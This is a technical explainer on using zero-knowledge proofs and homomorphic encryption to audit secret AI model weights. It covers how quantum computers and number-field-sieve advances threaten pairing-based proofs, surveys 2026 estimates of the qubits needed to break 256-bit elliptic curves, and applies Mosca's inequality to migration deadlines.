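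Its setup has several secrets, including *τ*, *α*, *β* and *δ*. If the three elements have the exponents *a*, *b* and *c*, the verifier's check, slightly simplified, is

*a* · *b* = *α* · *β* + *p* + *c* · *δ*,

where *p* depends only on the public inputs. An honest prover works with published elements that encode the circuit's equations, and it can satisfy the check only if its secret weights satisfy those equations. A forger who knows the setup secrets can ignore the circuit. Suppose that *α* = 3, *β* = 5, *δ* = 4 and the statement gives *p* = 20. The forger picks *a* = 6 and *b* = 9 at random and solves 54 = 15 + 20 + 4*c* modulo 101. The answer is *c* = 30, since 4 × 30 = 120 = 101 + 19.

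Part of a Groth16 setup is specific to one circuit, whereas one KZG setup serves every circuit up to a certain size. With Groth16, the regulator would therefore need a new ceremony for each new model architecture, probably with fewer participants than a ceremony that a whole industry relies on. A quantum attacker would have to recover each circuit's secrets separately, but this is a small obstacle because each secret is the discrete logarithm of a published element.

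*Bionetta* (2025) describes a tool that uses a variant of Groth16 to let people prove things about a model on their own devices. Its verification keys are 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 4.2 megabytes for ezkl on the models tested. But Bionetta writes the weights into the circuit, so whoever runs the setup has to see them, which makes it a poor choice for auditing a secret model.

Babbush and colleagues' paper contains a real audit of a secret object, an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic curves. To show that they had the circuit without publishing it, they committed to it with SHA-256, derived about 9,000 test inputs from it with another hash function, and proved that it gave the right answers. The last step wraps the result in a Groth16 proof. If someone builds the quantum computer that the paper warns about, its owner will be able to forge such proofs.

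### Systems without a setup secret

Some proof systems avoid the ceremony. Bulletproofs and Hyrax, for example, use Pedersen commitments with one public element for each number in a list, and designers can derive these elements by hashing a public phrase.

Bulletproofs proves a claim about a long list by having the prover repeatedly fold the list in half, using random multipliers from the verifier. A list of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds, and the prover sends only two group elements in each, but checking the proof takes time proportional to the length of the list. Hyrax arranges the numbers in a square and commits to each row, which makes proofs longer but checking faster.

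A quantum computer can still calculate the exponent that links two of the public elements, which lets the forger change two of the committed numbers without changing the commitment, as in the Pedersen example. One such exponent is enough to open the list to a false value at almost any test point. Babbush and colleagues therefore include Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs among the targets of on-setup attacks, even though no one ever knew a setup secret for either.

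*NanoZK* (2026), for example, proves each layer of a language model separately. It uses Halo2, a general-purpose proof system, on a curve called Pallas. A commitment of about 64 bytes ties the output of one layer to the input of the next. A forger who computed a discrete logarithm on this curve could open the commitment to one set of numbers for the first layer and another set for the next. Each layer would be correct, but together the layers would describe a computation that never took place. The numbers would stay hidden because the commitment is perfectly hiding.

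### Why the weights stay hidden

Groth16 shows most clearly why a quantum computer doesn't expose the weights. An honest prover calculates *a* = *α* + *u* + *rδ*, where *u* depends on the weights and *r* is a fresh random number. In the example, an attacker who has computed every discrete logarithm knows that 3 + *u* + 4*r* = 6. As with a Pedersen commitment, exactly one *r* fits each possible *u*, so this equation reveals nothing about *u*. The exponent *b* contains its own random number and reveals just as little. The attacker can then use the verifier's equation to calculate *c* from *a*, *b*, the public inputs and the setup secrets, so *c* reveals nothing more.

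Honest proofs therefore have exactly the same probability distribution as forged proofs such as (6, 9, 30), which the forger made without any weights. Cryptographers say the proofs can be simulated perfectly. An attacker can learn nothing from an honest proof that it couldn't learn from one it made up itself. This assumes that the public parameters have the right form, which the developer can check before using them.

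Chen and colleagues define zero-knowledge in the same way, with an imaginary simulator that knows *τ* and produces valid proofs without the secret weights. A real attacker who recovers *τ* can do the same. The court can't detect the forgery from the proof itself, because a perfectly simulated proof is indistinguishable from a real one. It would need other evidence of who made the proof and when.

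a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* states the general rule that zero-knowledge survives quantum attacks even in SNARKs built on elliptic curves, so there is nothing in them to harvest now and decrypt later. This is right for Groth16 and for other systems that mask every value they reveal with enough randomness. It is too broad as a statement about everything that people call a zero-knowledge proof. If a tool hid the weights with ElGamal commitments, for instance, a quantum computer could read them.

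### Proofs that do leak

Without the random masks, an ordinary computer can sometimes recover the weights. In the neuron example, the prover told the verifier that *A*(7) = −3. Since *A* is a straight line through the two weights, this gives one equation relating them, and a second opening at another point would determine both. Recovering a row of 4,096 weights would take 4,096 openings at different points. If the developer made a separate proof for each of the 10,000 chemistry questions, and each proof opened the row once, the auditor would have more than enough openings to recover it.

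Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding a random multiple of *X*^*n* − 1 to each secret polynomial. This multiple is zero on every row of the table, so it leaves the weights there unchanged but randomizes the values everywhere else. For the neuron, the prover could use *A*(*X*) + *k*(*X*² − 1) with a random *k*. Its value at 7 is −3 + 48*k*, which takes every value modulo 101 for exactly one *k*. One random number masks only one revealed value, so the prover needs a random polynomial with enough coefficients to mask every value the proof reveals.

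Many newer tools use the sumcheck protocol, in which the prover reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single point, one variable at a time. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) warns that ordinary sumcheck messages reveal the witness, which here includes the weights, and uses BlindFold to hide it. The prover sends Pedersen commitments in place of the messages, adds a random multiple of a random witness to the real one, and opens only the total. The random witness masks the real one much like a one-time pad, so the real one should stay hidden even from a quantum computer.

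Readers of benchmarks need to check whether the timing included this step. For the language model GPT-2, Benno and colleagues list six stages that add up to their total of about 38 seconds. BlindFold isn't one of them, so the proofs they timed may not have been zero-knowledge. But they describe BlindFold's circuit as very small compared with the main computation, so the extra time may be modest.

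Other designers give up secrecy on purpose. *Sable*'s proofs expose enough to publish the model. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all intermediate values with a tree of hashes, and the verifier then inspects a randomly chosen path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, while the older system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a complete run of the same model. But each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and contains the weights along the path, so a client who requested enough proofs could collect a large part of the model.

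A KZG commitment without a mask leaks far less than an unmasked opening. A quantum attacker who computes its discrete logarithm learns *f*(*τ*), along with *τ*. In the example, this gives a single equation for the polynomial's three coefficients, 100*a* + 10*b* + *c* = 24 modulo 101, which has 101² = 10,201 solutions. For a row of 4,096 8-bit weights, about 2^32,514 candidates would fit the commitment, and the attacker could not tell which was right.

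The protection comes from the length of the row. A row of thirty 8-bit weights contains only 240 bits, less than the 254 bits in *f*(*τ*), so an attacker could probably recover the weights with standard lattice methods. An unmasked commitment also lets anyone confirm a guess about the weights, as an unsalted hash does. Commitments to a layer's outputs give an attacker more equations involving the same weights. Developers who want the weights to stay secret for decades should mask every commitment, which adds very little overhead.

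### Number-field-sieve attacks on BN254

Soundness can also weaken without a quantum computer. BN254, which some papers call alt_bn128, is one of the most widely used curves for pairing-based proofs. Its designers aimed for 128-bit security, and the best known attack on the curve's own group takes about 2^127 steps.

The pairing gives attackers another way to find *τ*. If they pair *g*^*τ* with *g*₂, they get *e*(*g*, *g*₂)^*τ*, which has the same exponent but lies in a finite field, where they can compute discrete logarithms with the number field sieve. For BN254, elements of this field are 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits long, which once seemed enough for 128-bit security. In 2016, however, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster version of the sieve for fields of this kind. Barbulescu and Sylvain Duquesne later lowered the estimate for BN254 to about 100 bits.

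A reduction from 128 to 100 bits cuts the work of an attack by a factor of about 270 million. At 10^18 operations a second, the 100-bit attack would still take about 40,000 years. BN254 isn't broken, but it has a much smaller security margin than its designers intended. These estimates ignore memory and communication requirements, which would make a real attack harder.

The stages of the sieve that require the most computation depend only on the field, so an attacker who had completed them could compute further discrete logarithms in that field with much less work. Every setup on BN254 uses the same field, so one very large computation could expose *τ* for all of them, including setups created later.

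Many designers have moved to BLS12-381, whose pairing maps into a field of 4,572 bits. Published estimates put it close to 128 bits of security. The longer curve helps very little against a quantum computer. Babbush and colleagues expect attacks on BLS12-381 to need a somewhat larger machine than attacks on 256-bit curves, but still think the first capable machines could carry them out. Pallas, the curve in *NanoZK*, doesn't have an efficient pairing, so this improvement in the sieve doesn't affect it. These attacks don't change what an attacker can learn from a properly masked proof.

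### What current tools use

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes tools such as ezkl, which translate models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system, from tools that redesign the proof system around the mathematics of neural networks. The redesigns matter because general-purpose systems require so much computation. Benno and colleagues put their overhead at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the computation needed to run the program. Chen and colleagues estimate that proving a single run of the language model Llama-2-7B with such a system could take hundreds of hours.

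| Tool | Proof system and curve | Model | Proof size | Proving time | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | Halo2 with KZG, BN254 | nanoGPT, 0.25 million parameters | – | 237 s | Benno and colleagues |
| ZKAudit | Halo2 | MobileNet v2; a recommendation model | – | – | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| ZKML | Halo2 | GPT-2 | 28 KB | 3,652 s | Peng and colleagues |
| zkLLM | Sumcheck with Hyrax, BLS12-381 | Llama-2-7B | 183 kB | 388 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
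| ZKTorch | KZG, BN254 | GPT-2 | – | 599 s | Chen and colleagues |
| Jolt Atlas | Sumcheck with a version of KZG | GPT-2, 125 million parameters | – | 38 s | Benno and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | Elliptic-curve commitments, BLS12-381 | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 17–20 MiB | 41–59 s, after 138–206 s to commit | *zkLLMPoT* |

The times give only a rough idea of progress, because the hardware and the tasks differ. ZKTorch ran on a server with 4 terabytes of memory, and Jolt Atlas on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Benno and colleagues took ezkl's time from its developers' benchmark, so their claimed seventeenfold speed-up doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Some proof sizes are also uncertain. Peng and colleagues list less than 10 kilobytes for zkLLM, but the table's figure of 183 kilobytes is more credible because it was measured using zkLLM's published code.

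ZKAudit comes closest to the chemistry audit in purpose. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe it as a way to prove properties of a model's training and data without revealing either, such as whether the developer used copyrighted material. For an earlier Halo2 circuit for MobileNet v2, an image classifier, Peng and colleagues report a proof of 5,952 bytes for a single image. A regulator could keep millions of such proofs on an ordinary hard drive.

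*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes commercial systems of this kind as still early-stage infrastructure. They have become much faster, but mostly without replacing the discrete-logarithm assumption, which Shor's algorithm breaks. Replacing it may not require a completely new design. When the verifier picks the challenges itself, the sumcheck protocol needs no hardness assumption, and neither does the related GKR protocol, which Zarinjouei, Zarezadeh and colleagues (2026) use in *zkRNN* to keep proofs about recurrent networks at roughly 18 kilobytes. In such tools, the discrete-logarithm assumption enters through the polynomial commitments, which designers can replace. Benno and colleagues suggest replacing theirs with lattice-based commitments, which would make the proofs larger.

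## When a quantum computer might compute discrete logarithms

The deadline for replacing those commitments depends on when somebody builds a quantum computer that can run Shor's algorithm on a 256-bit curve. In 2026, four teams estimated how large that computer would have to be, each for a different kind of hardware. Their designs use about 10,000 to 500,000 qubits and would take from under half an hour to more than two years. When the first of these estimates came out, the most advanced quantum processors had a few hundred qubits.

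### Logical qubits, physical qubits and Toffoli gates

A physical qubit is a device, such as a small superconducting circuit or a single trapped atom, that stores the quantum counterpart of a bit. Heat, stray light and electrical noise easily disturb it. Good qubits fail about once in a thousand operations, but the attack takes tens of millions of steps on more than a thousand qubits. Without error correction, the computation would fail almost immediately.

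Error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones. In the surface code, the best understood scheme, the physical qubits sit on a square grid and the machine repeatedly checks whether neighbours agree. The checks show where an error has probably happened without revealing the data. If physical errors are rarer than a threshold of about 1%, the logical error rate falls by roughly the same factor each time the grid is enlarged. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* puts the requirement at hundreds of physical qubits per logical qubit.

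A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Quantum arithmetic consists largely of these gates, and they are resource-intensive because most error-correcting codes don't provide a direct way to apply them. The machine has to prepare "magic states" in a separate area and use up a fixed number of them for each gate. Researchers therefore treat the number of Toffoli gates as a rough measure of how long a computation takes.

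*Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026), from the quantum computing company IonQ, describes a circuit that uses 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) multiply these two numbers in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* to get the size of the computation, about 57 billion. The chance that a given logical qubit fails during a given gate has to be well below one in 57 billion.

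Adding points on the curve, the elliptic-curve version of multiplying two group elements, takes nearly all the gates. IonQ's circuit handles the exponents 16 bits at a time. It looks up one of 2^16 precomputed points and adds it to a running total. It does this 28 times, and each addition takes about 1.4 million Toffoli gates. A way to add two points with fewer gates would reduce the gate count of the whole attack by nearly the same proportion.

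### Google's estimate and the open circuits that followed

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues announced two circuits for attacking secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin's signatures. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimate that either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates, assuming a flat chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours and one operation in a thousand fails.

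The running time depends on how quickly the control electronics react to a measurement, which takes about 10 microseconds. With a 50% allowance for overhead, each Toffoli gate takes 15 microseconds, so 70 million take 18 minutes and 90 million take 23. The nine-minute figure in many news reports applies to an attacker who completes half the computation before seeing the key. The shorter time matters for intercepting a Bitcoin payment, but an attack on an audit doesn't need to be that fast.

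Google builds superconducting quantum computers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. To avoid helping attackers, it published only a zero-knowledge proof of its circuits, but in June André Schrottenloher published circuits of similar size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). The blockchain company Eigen Labs had already launched a public contest on 30 May using verification software that Google had released, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026).

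*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the number of qubits times the number of Toffoli gates for a single point addition. By late July they had cut this product by 86%, to less than half of Google's figure. The comparison slightly overstates their improvement over Google, because the contest's circuit is given one of the two points in advance, whereas the full attack has to look it up in superposition. A version that can do this lookup needs 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, which puts the product about a third below Google's, and it gave the right answer on 99.8% of random inputs. Many of the paper's authors work for blockchain companies, including StarkWare, whose hash-based proofs Shor's algorithm doesn't break.

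*Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) describes a circuit that uses only 835 qubits but about two billion Toffoli gates, 22 times as many as Google's smaller circuit. A longer computation needs more reliable logical qubits, each of which takes more physical qubits to build, so the low qubit count is misleading.

A circuit from October avoids most of that penalty. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it performs a point addition with 893 qubits and stays within Google's limit on Toffoli gates. *The Quantum Clock Just Jumped Forward* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026) attributes the circuit to research led by Jieyi Long of Theta Labs, another blockchain company. The new circuit uses about a quarter fewer logical qubits than Google's, but the number of physical qubits may not fall by as much,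 because some of them produce magic states rather than store data.

### Atoms, ions and cat qubits

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine that could be 50 times smaller than Google's. It would use single atoms as qubits, hold them with lasers, and move them during the computation so that distant ones can interact. This allows much denser error-correcting codes. One encodes 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, not counting the extra qubits that check for errors.

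The machine would also be slow. Cain and colleagues assume that one round of checks takes a millisecond, about a thousand times longer than on a superconducting chip. In their design with 11,961 qubits, a Toffoli gate takes about a quarter of a second and the attack takes 264 days. The paper's formulas imply that the smallest design, with 9,739 qubits, would take roughly two and a half years.

With about 26,000 qubits, the time falls to 10 days. This version carries out up to 130 Toffoli gates at once, using a method that researchers have simulated on only about ten simultaneous measurements. The paper calls its estimate preliminary. Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin's cryptography* notes that the paper's nine authors all own shares in Oratomic, which is developing such machines, and that six work there.

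IonQ's machine would use 19,397 trapped ions and run for 25.7 days, with a 63% chance of success. An attacker can check the answer on an ordinary computer and try again if it's wrong, so the attack would take about 41 days on average. All fourteen authors work at IonQ, which also sells protection against quantum attacks. In its press release, IonQ says it will produce a 10,000-qubit system in 2027 and that its roadmap reaches the scale of this attack in about 2028.

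The fourth estimate, from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), is 29,588 qubits and about an hour. Nine of the paper's ten authors work at the French company Alice & Bob. Qubits suffer from two kinds of error, bit flips and phase flips. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that make bit flips extremely rare but phase flips somewhat more common. The error-correcting code then only has to correct phase flips, which takes far fewer physical qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues call their estimate a rough upper bound because they reused components designed for factoring.

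Their result assumes no bit flips during the computation. Factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take their machine three days and require each qubit to go about a hundred years between flips. Even their smallest benchmark, a 21-minute computation, requires about two months between flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If qubits went only an hour between flips, the RSA machine would need about twice as many qubits.

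| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues (Google) | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | One error per thousand operations across the whole machine |
| Cain and colleagues (Oratomic) | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days | 130 Toffoli gates at once, one round of checks per millisecond |
| Häner and colleagues (IonQ) | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | A machine that runs for weeks without a fatal error |
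| Pappalardo and colleagues (Alice & Bob) | Cat qubits | 29,588 | About an hour | No bit flips |

The logical figures are more trustworthy than the physical ones. Anyone can run the open circuits and count their gates, and several independent groups have reached similar totals. The physical figures depend on assumptions about hardware, made by researchers whose employers hope to sell it.

### From Bitcoin's curve to the curves used in proofs

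None of these estimates covers the curves used in pairing-based proofs, although Babbush and colleagues expect the first capable machines to threaten those curves too. The resources needed to attack a curve depend mostly on the size of its finite field and the length of its group order. A point's coordinates are elements of the field, so the field's size determines how many qubits the machine needs to store a point. The exponents are as long as the group order, so that length determines how many points the machine has to add.

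Babbush and colleagues put the number of logical qubits at about 4.5 for every bit, for curves whose field and group have the same size. Applying this to the field alone gives a rough comparison:

| Curve | Field size | Group order | Logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 | 256 bits | 256 bits | 1,150 |
| BN254 | 254 bits | 254 bits | 1,140 |
| Pallas | 255 bits | 255 bits | 1,150 |
| BLS12-381 | 381 bits | 255 bits | 1,710 |

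BN254 and Pallas are therefore about as exposed as Bitcoin's curve. Attacking BLS12-381 takes about the same number of additions, but with longer numbers. If the number of gates per addition grows with the square of the field size, each addition takes 2.2 times as many gates, and the total rises from Google's 90 million to about 200 million. At 15 microseconds per gate, the attack would take 50 minutes instead of 23, on a machine with perhaps 50% more logical qubits.

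Some of the recent savings might not carry over to BN254 and BLS12-381. The prime behind secp256k1, 2^256 − 2^32 − 977, is so close to a power of two that remainders are easy to calculate. The contest's circuits use this, and the primes behind the other two curves don't have such a convenient form. But Guang and colleagues shorten their lookup tables with six symmetries of secp256k1, and both pairing curves have the same symmetries because their equations also have the form *y*² = *x*³ + *b*.

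An attacker who wants the setup secret *τ* has no deadline, so slow machines would do nearly as well as fast ones. Guang and colleagues at the University of Colorado show how such an attacker could replace one long computation with 102 shorter ones, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, and combine the results on an ordinary computer. They prove that splitting the computation alone would shrink the largest piece by less than half within their budget. With more efficient additions as well, the largest piece becomes 3.87 times smaller than IonQ's single run. At Google's assumed speed, the machine would have to work without a serious error for about three minutes at a time. The whole attack would take five hours, which is too slow to intercept a payment but fast enough to recover *τ*.

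### What existing machines can do

In March 2026, Cain and colleagues reported that researchers working on neutral-atom computers had run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms, and had trapped 6,100 atoms without computing on them. A round of error checks took several milliseconds, whereas Cain and colleagues' estimate assumes one millisecond. Nobody has yet combined these capabilities at scale.

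IonQ's design is about 200 times the size of existing trapped-ion machines. *Resource Estimation for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Programs* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper from the same year on a 98-qubit computer built by Quantinuum, one of IonQ's competitors. To keep to its roadmap, IonQ would have to build a machine a hundred times that size by the end of 2027.

The attack requires better superconducting qubits as well as more of them. In *Nature* in 2025, Google reported that a grid of 101 physical qubits had stored one logical qubit with an error rate of about one in 700 per round of checks, and that each step up in grid size roughly halved the rate. The attack needs a rate of roughly one in a trillion. Reaching that rate by enlarging the grid would take several thousand physical qubits per logical qubit, but Google's estimate is based on about 400. The qubits would therefore have to perform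 noticeably better than those in the experiment, although Babbush and colleagues describe their assumed hardware as a scaled-up version of existing processors.

Shor's algorithm has so far been run only on tiny problems. In April 2026, an IonQ paper, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing with Trapped Ions* (2026), said that 15 was the largest number anyone had factored with it on a quantum device. That same month, Project Eleven (2026), a company that sells post-quantum security, awarded a one-bitcoin prize for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a publicly accessible quantum computer. Such a key has only 32,767 possible values, so someone testing about 23,000 random guesses on a laptop would have an even chance of finding it. The result therefore means little unless the quantum computer's output was clearly better than random.

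Babbush and colleagues argue that a 256-bit attack need not be decades away, because they think quantum computing advances in jumps, when someone overcomes an obstacle to building larger machines. A team that had overcome all the obstacles might quickly go from breaking 32-bit keys to breaking 256-bit keys. They also expect developers to become more secretive as they get closer, so the first sign of a capable machine could be stolen cryptocurrency. This is a reason not to wait for a warning, though it doesn't show when the obstacles will be overcome.

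### Forecasts and deadlines

a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains*, published in December 2025, calls a capable machine in the 2020s highly unlikely. It argues that no platform combines enough qubits with sufficiently low error rates and enough connections between them, and that companies use the term "logical qubit" too loosely. The article appeared before the new estimates, which made the target much smaller but didn't improve any existing machine. Its publisher invests in blockchain companies that would have to pay for a migration, so the sceptics have commercial interests too.

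Google is acting as if the danger could arrive sooner. In March 2026 it set a target of 2029 for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who co-wrote the Google paper, said that month that he saw at least a 10% chance of a quantum computer recovering a secp256k1 key by 2032, although he thought it unlikely before 2030. Long and colleagues cite a more aggressive forecast by Pierre-Luc Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, which places a full 256-bit attack between 2027 and 2033 under stated assumptions about hardware. Dallaire-Demers also co-wrote *ECDSA.Fail*.

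These positions are closer than they seem, because someone can believe both that such a machine is unlikely before 2030 and that a 10% risk by 2032 is too high for anything that has to last.

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani regularly survey experts for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation. In the 2024 edition, 32 experts estimated the chance that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within a day would exist within ten years. The average was between 19% and 34%, depending on how Mosca and Piani interpreted the ranges that the experts chose. The same experts would presumably give a higher figure for elliptic curves today, because the survey predates the 2026 estimates and elliptic curves are easier to break. Pappalardo and colleagues, for example, estimate that an attack would take three days for RSA-2048 and an hour for the elliptic curve secp256k1.

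Governments have set deadlines for replacing vulnerable cryptography without committing to a forecast of when quantum computers will break it. In a draft, NIST, the American standards agency, proposes discouraging keys at the 112-bit level, such as RSA-2048, after 2030 and prohibiting all quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2035. Long and colleagues also cite federal guidance to replace signatures in sensitive government systems by 2031. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to finish migrating by 2035, and the EU wants high-risk systems to be ready by the end of 2030, according to its roadmap.

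These dates largely reflect how long governments think a migration takes. NIST's draft covers signatures and key exchange, but not SNARKs, so a developer could meet every deadline and still be producing pairing-based proofs for audits in 2036.

### Mosca's inequality

Mosca proposed a rule for deciding when to start migrating to a new system. Let *X* be the number of years something has to stay secure, *Y* the number of years the migration will take, and *Z* the number of years until someone can break the current system. If *X* + *Y* > *Z*, it's already time to start.

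*Y* matters because people keep using the old system until the migration is complete. If a developer starts migrating at the end of 2026 and takes three years, it will still be creating vulnerable records in late 2029. A record created then that has to last ten years would need the old assumption to hold until the end of 2039.

The table applies the rule to three cases. The three-year migration matches Google's target, and the nine-year migration matches NIST's final date. The lifetimes of the weights are only examples. The weights travel over a connection that relies entirely on elliptic curves.

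| What has to last | *X* | Safe only if no break before the end of: three-year migration | Nine-year migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit record | 10 years | 2039 | 2045 |
| Weights that lose their value quickly | 3 years | 2032 | 2038 |
| Weights that stay valuable or dangerous | 20 years | 2049 | 2055 |

Suppose the break comes at the end of 2032, so that *Z* is 6. For the audit record, the sum is 10 + 3 = 13, so the developer should already be migrating. For the long-lived weights, the sum is 23, and no plausible migration would be fast enough, since even weights sent today would have to stay secret until 2046. For the short-lived weights, the sum is 3 + 3 = 6, which equals *Z*, so any delay in the migration would expose some of them.

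For connections, *Y* can be very short. Babbush and colleagues note that post-quantum cryptography already protects some internet traffic, so a developer can insist on it before sending anything to an evaluator. This won't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded. In the chemistry audit, that traffic would expose the emails and access credentials but not the doubly encrypted weights.

The rule is too strict for proofs in one respect. A developer can't re-encrypt an eavesdropper's copy, but if it has kept the weights, the salt and the questions, it can replace an old proof before the break by proving the same statement under a new system. For a ten-year record, the old assumption then has to last only until the developer has replaced the archive as well. But a company that has closed down or fallen out with its regulator may not do this in time, or at all.

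### The bank's five to ten years

Scaramuzza and colleagues chose a pairing-based proof system for their bank because the proofs matter for five to ten years and they expected capable quantum computers to take longer to arrive. They compared *X* with *Z* and left out *Y*. That comparison works for a single proof made in 2026 that nobody will need after 2031. Few forecasters expect a break by then, although the window that Long and colleagues cite would allow one.

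A bank will keep producing proofs until it switches to another system. If it switches in 2029, its last pairing-based proofs will matter until between 2034 and 2039. Experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of a machine that breaks RSA-2048 by about 2034, the early end of that range, at 19% to 34%. If the bank waits until 2035, those dates become 2040 and 2045, and the reasoning then depends on quantum computers arriving much later than many experts expect.

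Ten years is also a minimum for some audit records, so the lower half of the paper's range doesn't apply to them. Projections can change within the lifetime of a proof. The best estimate of the physical qubits needed to break a 256-bit curve fell from about 9 million in 2023 to under half a million three years later.

A forged credit-risk proof in 2036 would be a nuisance, but the bank could reasonably accept that risk to get small proofs and mature tools, as long as it budgets for replacing them. This argument is much weaker for the chemistry audit, because the developer may have a strong motive to forge the old proof just when a court needs it.

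## Encrypted weights and the lattice problems that protect them

The evaluator's ciphertexts contain the whole model, and anyone who works out the developer's secret key can read it. A forged proof could mislead a court in 2036, but it wouldn't reveal the model. Homomorphic encryption doesn't use elliptic curves, so Shor's algorithm poses no known threat to it. Its security comes from learning with errors (LWE) or, in nearly every practical system, from a more structured version of LWE. In 2026, AI systems helped find new attacks on structured problems of this kind, but none of those attacks works on real keys.

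### Encrypting and adding bits with LWE

The secret in LWE is a list *s* of *n* numbers modulo *q*. A sample consists of a random list *a* and the number *b* = *a* · *s* + *e* modulo *q*. Here *a* · *s* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and *e* is a small random error. The attacker has to find *s* from many samples.

In a toy example, *q* = 97 and the secret is (3, 5). To encrypt a bit, the developer makes a sample and adds 48, about half of 97, if the bit is 1. With *a* = (10, 20), an error of 1 and the bit 1, the product is 10 × 3 + 20 × 5 = 130, or 33 modulo 97. So *b* = 33 + 1 + 48 = 82, and the ciphertext is (10, 20) and 82. To decrypt it, the developer subtracts 33 from 82 and gets 49, which is much closer to 48 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

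Now the developer encrypts the bit 0 with *a* = (7, 30) and an error of 2. The product is 171, or 74 modulo 97, so *b* = 76. The evaluator knows neither the secret nor the bits but can add the two ciphertexts, which gives *a* = (17, 50) and *b* = 158, or 61 modulo 97. The developer computes 17 × 3 + 50 × 5 = 301, or 10 modulo 97, and subtracts it from 61. The result is 51, so the sum of the bits is 1. If both bits had been 1, the result would have been close to 96, which is next to 0 modulo 97.

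The errors of 1 and 2 have become an error of 3. Decryption gives the wrong result once the error exceeds about 24, and multiplications make the error grow much faster than additions do. Before that happens, the evaluator has to "bootstrap" the ciphertext by running the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext with the same content and a smaller error.

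Without the errors, an attacker could use school algebra to find the secret from two samples. Even with the errors, an attacker could test all 9,409 possible secrets in this toy example and keep the one that leaves only small remainders. Real secrets have hundreds or thousands of entries, which is too many to test every possibility.

Plain LWE needs a new random list for every number it hides. Ring-LWE saves space by treating the lists as polynomials and replacing *X*^*n* with −1. In the toy example, which works modulo 97, the product of 10 + 20*X* and 3 + 5*X* is 27 + 13*X*. One random polynomial gives two equations about the secret, 10 × 3 − 20 × 5 = 27 and 20 × 3 + 10 × 5 = 13. When *n* is 65,536, it gives 65,536 equations. But these equations all use the same coefficients in a different order, with some signs changed, and an attacker might be able to exploit that pattern.

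Module-LWE uses short lists of polynomials. ML-KEM, the lattice scheme that NIST standardised for agreeing on encryption keys, relies on it.

### Testing a model under encryption

In the chemistry audit, the developer keeps the secret key to itself. It sends the evaluator the encrypted weights and the evaluation keys, which allow multiplication and bootstrapping but not decryption.

The developer decrypts the answers but never sees the questions, so the evaluator can reuse them next year. But the developer can lie about the answers. If it returned random letters, the model would score about 25% and look harmless. To catch this, the evaluator could shift each encrypted answer by a secret number of letters and mix in encryptions of letters it already knows. A developer who answered at random would get about three-quarters of the known letters wrong. This works only if the developer can't recognise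 the planted ciphertexts, for instance by the size of their errors.

Most research on encrypted language models uses CKKS, which *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes as a Ring-LWE scheme for approximate arithmetic. CKKS packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and calculates with all of them at once. For Llama-3-8B, *Cachemir* (2026) uses polynomials of degree 65,536 and a 1,763-bit modulus, so a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up 29 megabytes. The model's 8 billion weights would need about 7 terabytes when encrypted, compared with 16 gigabytes for the original, although the developer could reduce the encrypted size by sending the weights with a smaller modulus.

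Published systems usually solve the reverse problem, in which a customer encrypts a prompt but the server's weights stay unencrypted. In *MOAI* (2026), processing one token with Llama-3-8B takes about 24 seconds of amortised GPU time per layer, or 13 minutes for all 32 layers. Three-quarters of that time is spent multiplying encrypted numbers by unencrypted weights. In the audit, the weights are encrypted too, so each multiplication takes more computation.

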